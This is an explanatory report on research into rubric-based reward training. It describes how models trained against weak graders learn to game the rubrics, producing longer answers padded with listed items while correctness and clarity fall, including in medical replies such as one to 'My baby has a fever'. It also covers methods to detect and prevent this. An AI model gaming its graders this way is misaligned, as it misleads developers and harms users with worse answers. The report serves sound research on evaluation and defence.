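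The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. The grader gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, when it inferred something the answer never stated, or when the answer was on the right topic but lacked the specific claim. A language model sorted the errors, so the proportions are approximate. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

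The insulin-pump rubric's criterion "Approval time and cost are correct and sourced" is risky because it combines four requirements, and a grader might accept a report that meets only three. Anyone who trains a model on that rubric should split the criterion and divide its weight among the parts.

Training with the weak grader still improved the medical model. Its score on the HealthBench benchmark rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger grader, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level. Much of the harm from the weak grader therefore came from training for too long. The training score kept rising almost to the end, so a developer who watched only that score would have had no reason to stop.

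Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a second grader. They let the model see the rubric while it wrote an answer, then calculated how likely it would have been to write that answer without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In every main run, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

When GPT-OSS-120B and the panel disagree, the panel may be wrong, because GPT-OSS-120B matched the grades of medical and science experts about as well as the panel members did, with a macro-F1 of about 0.80. GPT-4o-mini matched the experts less well, at about 0.75, so the evidence that the model exploited the grader's mistakes is stronger for GPT-4o-mini.

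### When the rubric leaves something out

Even with an accurate grader, judges preferred the trained model's answers only when they had the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the original model and the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. The three panel models judged each pair twice, once with the rubrics and once without. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them.

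Here are the average ratings that the panel gave without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or for avoiding something. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained model's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. The link to the rubrics is a correlation, since the researchers didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance.

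The graders without the rubrics also followed instructions that amounted to a small rubric. They had to rate conciseness and relevance separately, pay special attention to false claims, and score a long list with several errors lower than a short, accurate answer. These criteria penalized what training had encouraged. Different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal, although the fall in factual correctness would still be a problem.

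The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and avoiding faults. On the 718 questions where both grading methods produced a clear winner, graders with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68%, and graders without it preferred the original model on 57%. A more balanced rubric may explain the difference, but the questions and the people who wrote the criteria were also different.

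### Does the scoring rule cause the problem?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to weighted averaging, which lets an answer that misses the key decision recover the lost points with easy additions. Attempt A similarly offset the points it lost for its contradictory recommendation with points for thoroughness.

To test this before training anything, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 medical questions and regraded them. Naming one more relevant item without explaining it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Recommending a needless, high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore gain points by dropping its most important recommendation and adding a medical term.

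They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions in several ways. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Training method | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
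| Weighted average | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted average, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted average, more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

In ProRubric, the researchers' own method, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a paragraph that ends with a condition for failure, such as delaying urgent care. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in that group and avoids the failure.

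The model trained on the weighted average replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral must not be buried in text. The ProRubric model's reply was about half as long and met both.

Changing only the scoring rule helps but doesn't solve the problem. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and even ProRubric recovered less than 40%. Missing criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues blame, could account for some of the remaining loss. Grouping may not be essential, since a single overall score did equally well in medicine, but in science only ProRubric made a sizable difference.

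All-or-nothing scoring also gives the model less to learn from during training. When the researchers merged the whole rubric into one pass-or-fail paragraph, about two thirds of the groups contained only answers with the same score. The model learns nothing from such a group, because every advantage is zero.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model trained to imitate good example answers reached an appropriateness of 66.3, above the original model, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Each example was the answer with the highest rubric score out of six. In medicine, then, using a rubric to choose examples worked better than using it as a reward, a result that deserves more attention than the paper gives it. However, the examples may have come from a stronger model, which would give imitation an advantage. Imitation also lowered the model's score on a set of difficult science questions.

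Rubric training isn't harmful everywhere. In writing, two model judges that saw no rubric preferred the model trained on the weighted average in at least 98% of the comparisons with a clear winner. In medicine, the judges disagreed about ProRubric. Among comparisons with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it to the original model in about two thirds, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the original in 80%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's paragraphs and assigned the scores in the table, although its verdicts agree with physicians' nearly as well as the average physician's do.

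### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, usually 30% to 50% of the criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, then earns points only some of the time. All answers to the same request are graded on the same remaining criteria so that their scores are comparable.

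The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the grader to train Qwen3 models of three sizes. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to questions from separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the largest model's science score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. With dropout, it peaked slightly higher and fell to about 53%. Dropout at 50% raised the average score over the last 200 steps by 7.0 points in science and 2.0 in medicine.

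Dropout therefore slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Stopping the ordinary run near step 200 would have been much better than training with dropout to the end. A developer would need a second grader, or a warning sign like the one above, to know when to stop. Claude costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, but an occasional check needs far fewer verdicts than training.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If a rubric states one requirement twice and each copy has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. When Yang and colleagues removed similar criteria together, scores rose by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. Removing 60% of the criteria lowered scores compared with removing none. Yang and colleagues ran almost every configuration only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

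### Repairing the rubric before training

*RubricArmor* looks for loopholes in a rubric before training begins. One model writes an answer meant to meet every criterion but fail the task. If the grader passes the answer and a separate judge confirms a serious fault, another model repairs the rubric. A reviewing model guards against bad repairs. For example, an answer can correctly name Paris as the capital of France but place the city in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name would give this answer full marks, so the repair adds a criterion about the location.

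The process runs for up to seven rounds. On sets of answer pairs with a known better answer, grading with the repaired rubrics identified that answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics the same model wrote in a single attempt. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria.

The researchers then trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures when compared with four other ways of generating rubrics. The gains varied a lot. On one benchmark that corrects for length, the smallest model's win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the newest model's rose only from 40.0% to 42.4%. GPT-4.1 judged all of these results. The researchers call their evidence on reward hacking indirect because they measured the quality of the trained models, not whether those models exploited the rubrics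 less.

### Adapting the criteria during training

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) shows that a grader can mark a criterion as met even when the answer lacks what it requires. Fan and Yoon used GPT-5.5 to delete the required content from 1,000 answers that had met a criterion. GPT-4o-mini still marked the criterion as met in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a heart procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

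One method gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Between stages of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model keeps missing, without letting optional ones outrank essential ones. It also rewrites vague criteria, so that "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". It keeps a rewrite only if grading with the new wording agrees better with a separate set of reference verdicts.

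MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary rubric training, depending on the model. PubMedQA consists of biomedical questions with known answers, so this result doesn't depend on a grader's taste. But the method changes several things at once, including an extra reward for answers from which another model can recover specific facts, so the overall gain doesn't show how much came from adapting the criteria. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a different way of adjusting weights during training did worse than keeping them fixed.

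### What people preferred

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, *Rubric Dropout*, *RubricArmor* and the study by Mahmoud and colleagues used only language models to judge the trained models' answers. People wrote some of the benchmarks' criteria and, in two cases, supplied verdicts that the researchers used to check their graders.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) is an exception, with a favorable result. The researchers extracted research goals and rubrics from published papers and trained a Qwen3 model to write research plans, using a fixed copy of the original model as the grader. In a 225-hour evaluation of plans for machine-learning research, experts preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the goals.

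This result is the most relevant to the pump company because a research plan is closer to a strategic report than a short medical answer is. It shows that training on a rubric can produce work that experts prefer, even when the grader is no stronger than the model. The experts judged only the plans, not the results of carrying them out. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite this work when raising the concern that improvements under self-grading may not persist with stronger graders.

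### Checking a model that may have trained on the rubric

An evaluator should keep some criteria out of training, and someone other than the rubric's author should write them. In the medical experiment, the score on the usual kind of criteria rose by about five points while the score on the physicians' separate criteria fell by more than half. The hidden criteria should cover faults to avoid as well as content to include, because the rubric used in training probably neglects faults. For the pump report, they might require that a board member can find the recommendation on the first page and that the report leaves out risks irrelevant to the decision.

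Hidden criteria also become less useful once a developer uses them to select a model. If a developer trains ten versions and keeps the one that scores best, the choice favors the version that happens to satisfy those particular criteria, so the evaluator needs new ones for the final test. *FrontierCode* and *sudo L7* keep their tasks or criteria secret for a similar reason. A high score on a public rubric is weaker evidence because a buyer usually can't tell whether the model was trained on it.

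The evaluator should also use a different method, because a stronger grader with the same rubric will miss the same omissions. One option is to repeat the validation procedure's expert comparison without a rubric, using reports from before and after training. The experts' instructions shouldn't favor either short or thorough reports.

It also makes sense to try the editing test before paying for any training. The company could delete the recommendation from a good pump report and name five more risks without analyzing them. If the score goes up, a model trained on that rubric will probably learn to write reports like the edited one.
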